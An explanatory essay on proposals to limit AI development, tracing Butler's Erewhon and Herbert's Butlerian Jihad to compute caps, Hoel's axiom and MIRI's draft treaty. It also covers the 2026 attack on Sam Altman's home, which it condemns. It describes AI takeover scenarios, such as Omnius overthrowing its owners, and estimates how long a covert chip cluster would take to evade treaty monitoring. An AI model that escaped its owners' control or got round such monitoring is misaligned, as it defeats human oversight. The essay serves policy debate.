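# Butlerian proposals to limit AI: restricting computing power and training data, and the case for a moderate version

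## What was the Butlerian Jihad, and what would a Butlerian policy limit?

A Butlerian proposal would forbid or limit the building of powerful artificial intelligence (AI). It aims to keep certain systems from existing, unlike a rule on how people use AI, such as a requirement to label AI-made political advertisements. The name comes from the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against computers in the distant past of *Dune*, Frank Herbert's 1965 science fiction novel. Many people who make such proposals do not use the name.

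The absolute version bans all general-purpose AI above a low level of ability, either indefinitely or until a very demanding condition is met. The moderate version limits the largest systems or the fastest growth, and leaves smaller, specialized or existing AI lawful. A hospital could keep its software for reading X-rays under either version. A company could train a new general chatbot up to some maximum size under the moderate version, but only a very weak one under the absolute version.

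Either way, lawmakers need a line between the machines they allow and the machines they forbid. People began arguing over where to draw it a century before *Dune*, soon after the idea of forbidding machines first appeared.

### Samuel Butler and the 271-year line

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before, and Butler applied Darwin's reasoning to machines. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, much faster than any animal had evolved. People kept and improved the machines that were useful to them, and this shaped machines as natural selection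 shapes animals. Butler concluded that humanity was creating its own successor, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as a farmer treats livestock, because they would need people to feed and repair them. The danger he described was dependence, as more people each day spent their lives tending machinery. He wrote that "every machine of every sort should be destroyed," without exception, and that humanity should return to its primeval condition. If this was impossible, he argued, then the servitude had already begun. That argument is clever but too broad, because it would also make people slaves of wheat, which they can't give up either.

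Nine years later, Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a traveler in an unknown country. In the preface to a revised edition, he recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The people of Erewhon have destroyed most of their machinery, and the traveler translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Unlike the letter, the treatise does not call for total destruction. It argues that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every tool and all knowledge of mechanics, so people should destroy only as many machines as they can do without.

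He admits that the machines in use are harmless, but he fears how quickly they are turning into something else, and he wants the more advanced ones destroyed because of what they will lead to. He doesn't expect a battle that would warn people in time. He expects each step to bring cheaper food and clothing, so most people will accept it, and machines will come to rule the people they once served too gradually for anyone to object.

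One Erewhonian writes a serious reply, arguing that a machine is a limb that a person keeps outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view, machines extend the abilities of the people who use them and are not a rival species to fear. He loses the argument, and the country then debates how much machinery to destroy.

The treatise called for the destruction of every invention of the past 300 years. Its writer would have preferred 500 and warned that anything under 300 would be too little. The country settled on 271 after the parties had argued for several years about the mangle, a machine for pressing laundry that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous, and 271 years was just long enough to include it.

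Regulating machines by age is practical because anyone can look up a date of invention, whereas there is no such way to check whether a machine is on its way to mastery. But a machine's age has no clear connection with its danger, and the Erewhonians adjusted their age limit to fit the one case they were fighting over.

Butler also describes a civil war over the policy between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", which reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won by using every improvement in weaponry then known and several new weapons invented during the fighting. They burned the engineers' workshops and all the treatises on mechanics. About three centuries later, when passions had cooled, antiquarians dug up the surviving fragments and recovered knowledge of the machines by working out what each had been for. They put the fragments in museums and had no wish to use the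 machines again.

How seriously Butler meant any of this is uncertain. Some reviewers read the chapters as an attack on Darwin. Butler denied this and told Darwin that his target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a work of theology that he thought misused analogy. The chapters partly parody such reasoning by having a series of plausible comparisons lead to the burning of workshops. But the worry about dependence on machines does not require the comparison with evolution, and Herbert's novels are based on that worry without making the comparison.

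### The Jihad in Herbert's novels

Herbert never narrated the Jihad in his six *Dune* novels, published between 1965 and 1985. It took place more than 10,000 years before the story begins, and readers learn of it from a glossary, scripture and what characters say or remember. *Dune notes*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, collects the main passages. In the glossary, Herbert defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G. (before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which runs all interstellar travel). Its chief commandment remains in the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture of Herbert's future: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

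The wording of the commandment varies within *Dune*. Early in the novel, the young hero, Paul Atreides, recites it to a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women who train mind and body for political ends. In a reader's transcription of the scene in Goodreads' *Frank Herbert's Dune Saga Collection Quotes*, Paul says "man's mind" where the glossary has "human mind". The Reverend Mother then tells him the scripture should have said, "Thou shalt not make a machine to counterfeit a human mind."

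Her verb matters because a ban on counterfeits would cover imitations and substitutes, whereas a ban on likeness could cover almost any device that calculates. A chess program, for example, resembles a mind in one thing it does, but it does not pass for a person or take a person's place in general. The people in the novels live under something close to the broader ban and have given up ordinary computers along with intelligent ones.

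The Reverend Mother also explains the revolt to Paul. People had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, she says, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". The later novels mostly agree with her. Leto II, the emperor in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), says the Jihad targeted "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", because people had set machines to take over their sense of beauty and their capacity for judgment. Elsewhere, a character with inherited memories of the Jihad hears a preacher say that humans must set their own guidelines and that machines cannot do this. According to an appendix to *Dune*, people adopted a new principle after the revolt: "Man may not be replaced."

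Gwern argues from these passages that the Jihad was not an uprising of robots trying to exterminate humanity. He points out that people attacked by killing machines would rally against the killing and have little reason to preach about guidelines. He also cites Paul's sister Alia, who carries her ancestors' memories of the period. She longs for a "compliant" machine to advise her and reflects that one could never distrust a machine, which would be absurd if she remembered machines trying to exterminate humanity.

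The case is good, though machines still have a part in the story. The glossary includes conscious robots, and in one passage Herbert writes that an artificial intelligence had once guided people. He also imagined machines that hunt humans to extinction, but in a possible future that Leto II works to prevent.

He did not admire the revolt, either. In one of the later novels, Odrade, a leader of the Bene Gesserit, recognizes "mob motivation" as the force behind the Jihad. *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume by other writers, gives a fuller and similarly unflattering history. In the passages that Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) reproduces, the Jihad loses its leader, Jehanne Butler, and then has no higher aim than smashing computers. It dwindles as fewer computers remain, and leaves behind poverty, opportunity and a lasting hatred of thinking machines.

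Herbert's nonfiction fits the reading in which people are the danger. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a 1980 guide to home computers, he wrote that the idea of computer intelligence one day winning out over human intelligence made good drama but would not happen. He blamed how people use their tools and the power structures that grow up around them. His 1968 article for the *San Francisco Examiner*, quoted in O'Reilly's critical study *Frank Herbert*, is closer to the novels. It imagines the history books of 2068, which describe a bloody revolt at the turn of the century, after the authorities had used computer files to persecute people with unpopular views. The rebels destroy most of the computers and erase the data. O'Reilly thinks the idea for the Jihad may have come from fears of this kind, but notes that Herbert wrote the article some years after *Dune*.

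The novels spend far more time on what replaced computers than on the revolt itself. "The Great Revolt took away a crutch," the Reverend Mother tells Paul, and schools arose to train human abilities in its place. Mentats learn to store great amounts of data and calculate probabilities, and noble families employ them as living computers. The Spacing Guild's navigators combine advanced mathematics with a drug, the spice melange, that lets them see a little way into the future and steer safely. The Bene Gesserit cultivate perception and self-control. O'Reilly thinks the real meaning of the Jihad in the books is the painful birth of a new science of the mind, in a society that had stopped trusting instruments over its own senses.

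The revolt leads to a grim political order. An emperor and the Great Houses rule a feudal system that lasts some ten thousand years, the Guild monopolizes interstellar travel, and the Bene Gesserit run a secret breeding program. If the revolt was meant to stop some people from enslaving others, it failed, and readers have taken this as a warning about how real limits on AI might affect the distribution of power.

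The ban also didn't end the attitude that Leto II complains of. Herbert describes one official who gives lip service to the Butlerian precepts but shows in everything he does that he prefers machines to people and statistics to individuals. He uses Mentats and enormous filing systems. On the planet Ix, engineers make a good living from devices that come close to violating the ban.

### The prequels and the disputed name

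After Herbert died in 1986, his son Brian Herbert and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson wrote a series of prequels, including *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), the first book of a trilogy about the revolt. Their Jihad is a war against robots. The Titans, a group of ambitious humans, exploit humanity's dependence on machines to seize power and rule for a century. They then give too much control to an artificial intelligence named Omnius, which overthrows them. Omnius and its robot armies dominate or enslave nearly all of humanity for 900 years. The revolt begins when Erasmus, an independent robot that experiments on human captives, kills the young son of a prisoner named Serena Butler. The revolt lasts almost a century and ends in human victory.

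Brian Herbert and Anderson have said they drew on notes Frank Herbert left behind. Gwern suspects they overstate the notes, and quotes Willis McNelly, the editor of *The Dune Encyclopedia*, who recalled planning a different prequel with Frank Herbert that would have followed the *Encyclopedia*'s version of events.

The two versions overlap, since even in the prequels the trouble starts with people who use machines to rule other people, and Omnius comes later. But they suggest different lessons for policy. In Frank Herbert's version, the danger comes from whoever owns the machines and from everyone else's willingness to depend on them. In the prequels, Omnius is dangerous no matter who owns it, because it escapes its owner's control. Present-day arguments for limiting AI draw on both fears, often without separating them.

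The source of the name is also disputed. In the fiction, the Jihad is named after a person, Jehanne Butler in the *Encyclopedia* and Serena Butler in the prequels. Critics have often assumed that Herbert was paying tribute to Samuel Butler. The shared theme makes this plausible, but it is an inference, and none of the passages Gwern collected contains an acknowledgment of Samuel Butler.

A rival account credits a friend of Herbert's, whom the blogger rainier96 identifies in *Rage against the machine* (2014) as Frank Butler, a lawyer in Stanwood, Washington. According to the blogger, Butler had been a community organizer who helped start the popular revolt against the R.H. Thomson Expressway in Seattle. The evidence is thin, as rainier96 admits. The only support the blogger could find for Butler's part in the campaign was a Wikipedia citation of a 2000 newspaper article.

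The dates also fit this account poorly. According to the local news site Capitol Hill Seattle (2024), the two main groups opposed to the city's freeways formed in 1968, three years after *Dune* came out. Opposition had begun earlier, with a lawsuit about two years after a 1960 vote to fund the road, so an organizer could have been active while Herbert was writing. Herbert could also have borrowed a friend's surname for reasons unrelated to freeways, and liked that it recalled the Victorian author too. The question remains open, but it matters little to the policy debate.

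### Compute and data

Butler's Erewhonians chose which machines to ban by age, and Herbert's scripture forbade machines that resembled a mind. Present-day proposals mostly aim to limit the computing power and training data used to make AI models.

The model behind a modern chatbot is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the parameters through a training run, in which a computer adjusts them to fit data. For a language model, most of the data is text, which software first cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program measures how far off the prediction was, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across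 trillions of tokens. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it normally leaves the parameters unchanged.

Compute is the computing power that training or inference uses. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, just as a car's distance is measured in miles and its speed in miles per hour. A law could limit either the size of training runs or the speed of chips.

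A simple rule gives the compute for training on text:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out each parameter's share of the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10^12) therefore takes about 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

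An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, a reasonable working figure, one chip would need about 95 years to finish the job, and a thousand chips would need about five weeks. The largest training runs now use well over a hundred times as much compute as this example, so companies build data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

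Because compute depends on the product of model size and training data, developers can trade one for the other within a fixed amount of compute. With 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, they could also train a model with 50 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on 1 trillion. A legal maximum on compute would therefore restrict the combination of size and data without fixing either. Under a limit on data, developers could still add parameters, but they would have less new text to train them on.

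The rule needs two adjustments for recent models. First, many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those parameters count. Second, developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating the attempts is inference, which the simple formula omits.

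Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since there is no error to trace back. The model in the example therefore uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces, or 2 × 10^14 for an answer of a thousand tokens. Six billion such answers would take as much computation as the training run, and a popular service can reach that number. Whether a limit covers inference as well as training therefore matters a good deal.

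More compute and more data have made models more capable for a reason that researchers can partly put into a formula. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and measure how badly each predicts text it has not seen. The error closely follows a curve of the form

error ≈ E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows. Published fits put both exponents, a and b, at very roughly a third, so ten times as many parameters cuts the second term by about half and does nothing to the third. Developers who enlarge only the model soon find that the shortage of data accounts for most of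 the remaining error, and the reverse holds if they add only data. Good results take both, and each further improvement costs several times as much as the one before.

Lower prediction error is useful because a model can only predict the next line of a proof or a repair manual well if its parameters encode something about mathematics or engines. The formula does not give the level of error at which a particular ability will appear, and no one can reliably calculate it in advance. A regulator who sets a limit in FLOP is using a measurable quantity as a proxy for the danger they care about, as the Erewhonians did with their 271-year cutoff.

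Compute is relatively easy to measure because advanced AI chips are physical objects. A handful of companies design them, even fewer have factories that can make them, and each chip leaves sales and shipping records. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. 100,000 H100s can draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is as much as a small city. Data is harder to track because a copy of a text collection costs almost nothing and fits on ordinary disks. But collections of trillions of tokens have identifiable sources, and some of those sources have owners who can object.

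Ideas are harder still to restrict. A better training method may be only a few lines of code, and a researcher who changes employers can remember it without taking any files. Better methods can also raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new method halves the compute needed, a training run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 2.4 × 10^24, and an inspector counting chips would see no difference.

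## How did a fictional war become an argument about real AI?

Gwern, the essayist who collected Herbert's passages about the Jihad, also wrote an early study of how governments could hold back real computers. In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, later revised), he asked whether anyone could stop computing power from getting cheaper. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to stop this trend, so the fact that it had held for decades was not strong evidence that it would be hard to stop. Governments had subsidized chip research since the Cold War, and the countries that made chips had been mostly at peace.

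### Chip factories as a control point

Gwern was mainly interested in brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Many people considered emulations untrustworthy and dangerous. The estimates he used put the hardware needed for emulation at between 10^18 and 10^43 FLOP per second, whereas an AI designed from scratch might need far less if its designers found good algorithms. Slower progress in chips would therefore make designed AI more likely to come first. Developers have since improved language models largely by using more compute, so control of the chip supply would affect designed AI more directly than Gwern expected.

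He chose chip factories as the place to intervene because so much of the world's electronics depends on so few of them. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the manufacturing. About 20 could make chips of an old and relatively coarse design, but only five could make the most advanced ones. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and in 2015 the Taiwanese company TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Small factories could not compete at such costs, so a government that drove the industry to decentralize would still slow it down. Factories would also be hard to hide because they need so much power and water.

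Gwern also looked for evidence that a disruption would have lasting effects. In October 2011, floods hit a region of Thailand that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. The backup company Backblaze found that its cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its September 2011 level. Gwern had assumed that prices would then resume falling at their old rate, and predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. He acknowledged that mergers may also have kept prices high, since they left only three manufacturers, which had less reason to undercut each other. The floods are also an imperfect comparison for regulation, because companies would have strong reasons to evade a limit on chips.

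He thought only states could use this control point. He expected terrorists to fail because the factories are easy to guard, the industry would rebuild, and violent groups rarely get what they want. He also expected that anyone who turned to violence over AI would probably be among those who had most misjudged the danger. But he did not recommend that states act. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries, and he wrote that "any delay in economic growth also kills." Accepting such harms would require a very solid case, and he said he could not make one.

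Other readers of *Dune* tried to explain why Herbert's characters gave up calculators along with intelligent machines. One explanation relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A program that sorts job applicants needs something it can read, such as a degree. Once applicants know this, they pursue the degree instead of the skill, and those with the most money and the best connections are the most successful. In this view, simple machines are the worst because they need the crudest signals. The proposed remedy is to have people with good judgment make such decisions instead of machines.

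This fits Leto II's complaint about a "machine-attitude", since an official who follows a fixed rule does the same damage as a program that follows it. But it would be a poor reason to limit computing power, because a program that rejects every applicant without a degree uses almost none.

### Hoel's axiom

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, turned the Jihad into a proposal for regulating research. He published *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 30 June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had warned for years that an AI able to improve itself might become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, and destroy humanity. Governments had done almost nothing in response, which Hoel blamed on the way these philosophers argued. They liked AI and wanted most of its promised benefits,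 he wrote, and they made their case in terms of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

He took his examples from Rob Reid, a science fiction writer and podcaster. Prevailing estimates had given a particular collider experiment a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. With six billion people alive, the expected loss was (6 × 10^9) / (5 × 10^7) = 120 lives, and nobody would fund an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Reid did the same calculation for AI. Even if superintelligence were 99.999 percent certain to be safe, the remaining one in 100,000 chance, multiplied by 7.5 billion people, would equal 75,000 expected deaths.

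Hoel objects that these calculations include only losses. Suppose the collider also has one chance in a billion of leading to faster-than-light travel, and so to a trillion lives on other planets. That adds 1,000 expected lives, which outweighs the 120 deaths. AI might also end poverty or make a nuclear war less likely. Since nobody knows the probabilities, anyone can answer an imagined disaster with an imagined utopia, and Hoel concludes that the total is useless.

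He is right about calculations that rest on guesses, but the gains and losses are less symmetrical than he suggests. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the benefits of AI would still be available in a hundred or a thousand years. Unless some other catastrophe came first, a pause would only delay those benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. People would lose the benefits they would have enjoyed in the meantime, which could be a large loss but is far smaller than the trillions of future lives in Hoel's example.

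Hoel's own case starts from bets that people refuse at any odds. He imagines tossing a biased coin that cures one sick person if it lands one way and wipes out humanity if it lands the other. Most people would refuse to toss it even if the odds of winning were trillions to one. He also cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no odds would make it rational for a parent to bet a child's life for a quarter. Hoel therefore says that opponents of AI should argue from a moral axiom, a rule that people accept without deriving it from a calculation. He suggests starting with Herbert's commandment.

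Hoel models his proposal on the taboo against human-animal hybrids. Scientists can make them, he writes, but the international community refuses to, in order to protect human dignity. He wants the same attitude toward strong AI, by which he means AI general enough to reason and act as a person does. He argues that researchers would create many disturbed minds before they got a healthy one, that they would kill or rewrite each failure, and that people would use the successful ones as slaves. Even a well-treated one, he writes, would be an "abomination", with no parents and no evolutionary history, and its mere existence would debase people. He thinks no scientific theory can settle whether such a machine has experiences, and he would rather treat consciousness as sacred than tinker with it in a laboratory.

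The precedent is less absolute than he suggests. A 2008 British law takes a moderate approach with a numerical limit. It lets licensed researchers create some embryos from human and animal material, but they may not implant them or keep them beyond 14 days.

Hoel would apply the axiom by putting the burden of proof on developers. Anyone making an AI would have to show that it cannot do certain things or pass certain general tests, that it is specialized in some fundamental way, and that it is not conscious in the way humans are. He was not worried about self-driving cars, and he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not yet strong AI. But OpenAI would have struggled to show that GPT-3 was specialized, because it could attempt almost any kind of writing. No developer could show this of a current chatbot, so in practice Hoel's test is an absolute version of a Butlerian proposal.

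### De Vries's reply

The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries answered Hoel the same year in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*. He agreed that people should not create abominations but thought nobody could carry out the test. No one knows how to detect consciousness in a machine, especially if it is unlike our own. A developer can find out whether an AI has a forbidden ability only by building and testing it. If the AI has that ability, the developer has already made what the law forbids and must decide whether to kill it.

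The forbidden abilities may also be inseparable from useful ones. De Vries cites Ryota Kanai, who proposed in 2017 to make AI accountable by enabling it to report its own internal states. Reporting internal states is one of the main functions of consciousness, so a law requiring AI to explain its decisions might encourage developers to build what Hoel would ban.

These objections are strong against a test for consciousness but weaker against the rest of the proposal. An inspector can learn a good deal about whether a system is specialized by giving it varied tasks. Lawmakers could also limit something developers know before they start, such as the compute for a training run, so nobody would need to build a machine to find out whether it was legal.

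De Vries also counts the benefits that a ban would sacrifice. Traffic accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, and if self-driving cars prevented a tenth of such deaths, they would save 135,000 lives a year. Hoel had set self-driving cars aside, so this weakens his case only if de Vries is right that nothing short of a ban on all AI research could rule out a conscious machine. De Vries also includes the happiness of future AIs who would never exist under a ban. He takes his title from a Ray Bradbury story in which a time traveler crushes a butterfly and changes history for the worse, and he thinks a ban could do similar damage. He also thinks it may be acceptable to create a few failed minds for the sake of many healthy ones. Hoel's axiom is meant to forbid that trade, so the two disagree about ethics as well as about what is practical.

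His final objection is that some countries, such as North Korea, would refuse to sign a moratorium and would use it to get ahead of their enemies. As Hoel himself observes, the commandment in *Dune* is so deeply embedded that no rogue state pursues AI. A real treaty would have to work without ten thousand years of habit behind it. De Vries preferred to involve ethics institutes in the development of strong AI, though they can only advise companies. One of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

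### Generative AI and holy war

Later writers used the name to argue against a different kind of machine. In *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Parker Settecase (2024) distinguishes conscious AI from unconscious AI, and general AI, which can do most of what a human mind can do, from AI that does one task. Science fiction usually warns about machines that are both conscious and general, but Settecase thinks machines that are neither are already doing the harm, above all generative AI, which produces text and images on request. In his subtitle, he suggests it may be time to "shun" it.

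People can shun a technology without laws or inspectors, but shunning it does little to restrain those who keep building it. Settecase also classifies chatbots, like chess programs, as AI for a single task. That classification was hard to defend even in 2024, when one chatbot could translate a letter, write software and explain a tax form.

James Poulos, editor at large of the conservative outlet Blaze Media, rejects the Jihad altogether. Readers of his 2021 book *Human Forever* had asked him when the real one would begin, and some assumed he favored it. *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* answers them on Christian grounds. Poulos argues that for about 500 years, Western movements have fought wars they considered so vital that any means became holy, and that each round produced deadlier weapons. Many people now hope that superhuman technology will free them from this cycle. In his view, a holy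 war against the technology would only continue the cycle. He reminds readers that humanity irradiates Earth in the story to destroy its machines, a detail from the prequels.

Poulos wants people to press the "off" button freely, out of love for humanity rather than hatred of machines. He is not defending the AI companies, and he attacks the argument that the printing press was worth the religious wars that followed it. His objection applies to war and to calls for airstrikes on data centers, but much less to an ordinary law. He does not explain what should happen if some companies decline to press the button.

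### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters that morning. Federal officials allege that he had kerosene, a lighter and an "anti-AI document" with him (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports from court documents that he had written about "our impending extinction". Moreno-Gama's username on the chat service Discord was "Butlerian Jihadist", according to the writer Charles McBryde, who cites an article in *The Guardian*.

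Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges and has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender told reporters in May that he had acted in "a mental health crisis" and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (Associated Press, 2026). A judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in jail as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News. By July his lawyer was describing his condition at the time of the alleged attack as acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defense was not seeking it. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether the evidence justifies a trial.

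After the attack, two groups that campaign against advanced AI, PauseAI and Stop AI, faced questions. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Stop AI also distanced itself from the attack and stressed that it advocates nonviolence. It had faced a similar problem in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man Stop AI had once described as an organizer. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said then that it was "deeply committed to nonviolence" and to a permanent global ban on superintelligence.

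Supporters of limits had practical reasons to condemn the attack as well as moral ones. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, argues that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also start to treat AI as a matter of national security. That would make public oversight and international agreements harder to achieve, and the limits on AI that the attacker wanted need both.

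### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Six weeks after the attack, people on Instagram and X announced that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. They meant *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. The encyclical begins with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together (Leo XIV, 2026).

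Both of those are construction projects, and the Pope does not condemn machines as such. In passages quoted by Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, he writes that technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil", but that it is "never neutral" because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. He asks people to build for the common good and to "remain human". Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* adds that he applies Catholic principles such as human dignity and solidarity to work, truth and the growing culture of power. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

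A Catholic could use these premises to argue for a strict limit on AI, on the ground that a few companies are gaining too much power. But the premises do not support a commandment against thinking machines, and the people who called the letter a Jihad were wrong.

McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, thinks that Herbert has been misread. He reads the Jihad as a story about domination, in which the target was the people who used machines to rule others, and calls it a war on technocracy rather than technology. He also warns against treating the Reverend Mother as a neutral witness, since her order sits near the top of the feudal society that followed the revolt. This is a good account of what Herbert feared, but McBryde goes too far when he says that the machines were never the target, since the rebels destroyed the computers too.

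### The merits of the war metaphor

The story does have some advantages for a campaign. Herbert's commandment is short, and people can agree with it without estimating the probability of extinction. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, generally because of nearer concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. A story about people who gave away their judgment and lost their freedom is closer to those concerns than one about a superintelligence that kills everyone. Herbert's story also presents refusal as a choice that a technically advanced society could make.

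But a slogan that covers so many targets is little help in drafting a law, because the campaigners who share it disagree about what to prohibit. Hoel wants to forbid general and possibly conscious machines, Settecase worries about image generators and chatbots, and McBryde opposes their owners. A ban on conscious AI might leave every image generator legal, and breaking up the largest AI companies might leave their models running under new owners.

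The violence in the story is another drawback of the name, though one username is poor evidence that a novel inspired an attack, especially when the defendant may have been psychotic. Opponents of AI are also not the only people who use alarming language. After the attack Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", but Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Still, warning about a danger is different from calling for a war. A group that adopted the name would have to keep explaining that it did not mean the war literally, and "jihad" would cause needless trouble with people who associate the word with Islam or terrorism.

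The name also fits the absolute version much better than the moderate one. People who want to cap the largest training runs have to negotiate a threshold and accept any run below it. They would let millions of people keep talking to machines that imitate human conversation, although the Reverend Mother's version of the commandment forbids such machines.

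## How would a cap on computing power work?

A compute cap is a legal maximum on computing power, above which nobody may train an AI model or, in some designs, run one. A compute threshold is milder, since developers may cross it but then take on duties such as reporting or testing. The European Union and California already have thresholds. No country has enacted a general cap. Researchers and campaigners have published detailed designs for one, with training limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

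### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has proposed the lowest limit. Its researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. MIRI published a shorter account, *Summary*, in May 2026. Other campaigners call the scheme "Plan S".

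The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would slightly exceed the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times that much computing power, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Many are free to download, so nobody could recall every copy. But further training of an existing model, known as post-training, would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

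The drafters would rather limit what models can do, and use computing power only as a proxy. They chose a cap below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 methods, leaving some room for those methods to improve, and they call their numbers guesses for negotiators to revise. Arms control treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the major naval powers scrapped dozens of warships.

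Developers would need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. They would first report the code, the data and the expected compute to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data center to check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

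All of this depends on a further limit, on how many chips people may keep outside monitored buildings. The draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets inspectors compare clusters built from different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the line by accident. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s do about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. To reach the training ban they would need

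10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume that the trainers use less precise numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and keep the chips busier. On either estimate, someone training in secret on one small cluster would wait years for a model weaker than DeepSeek-V3.

The limit on post-training is less secure because it is ten times lower. The same 16 chips could reach it in about six months, or about ten weeks at the faster rate. A group could therefore illegally improve an old model much sooner than it could train a new one from scratch.

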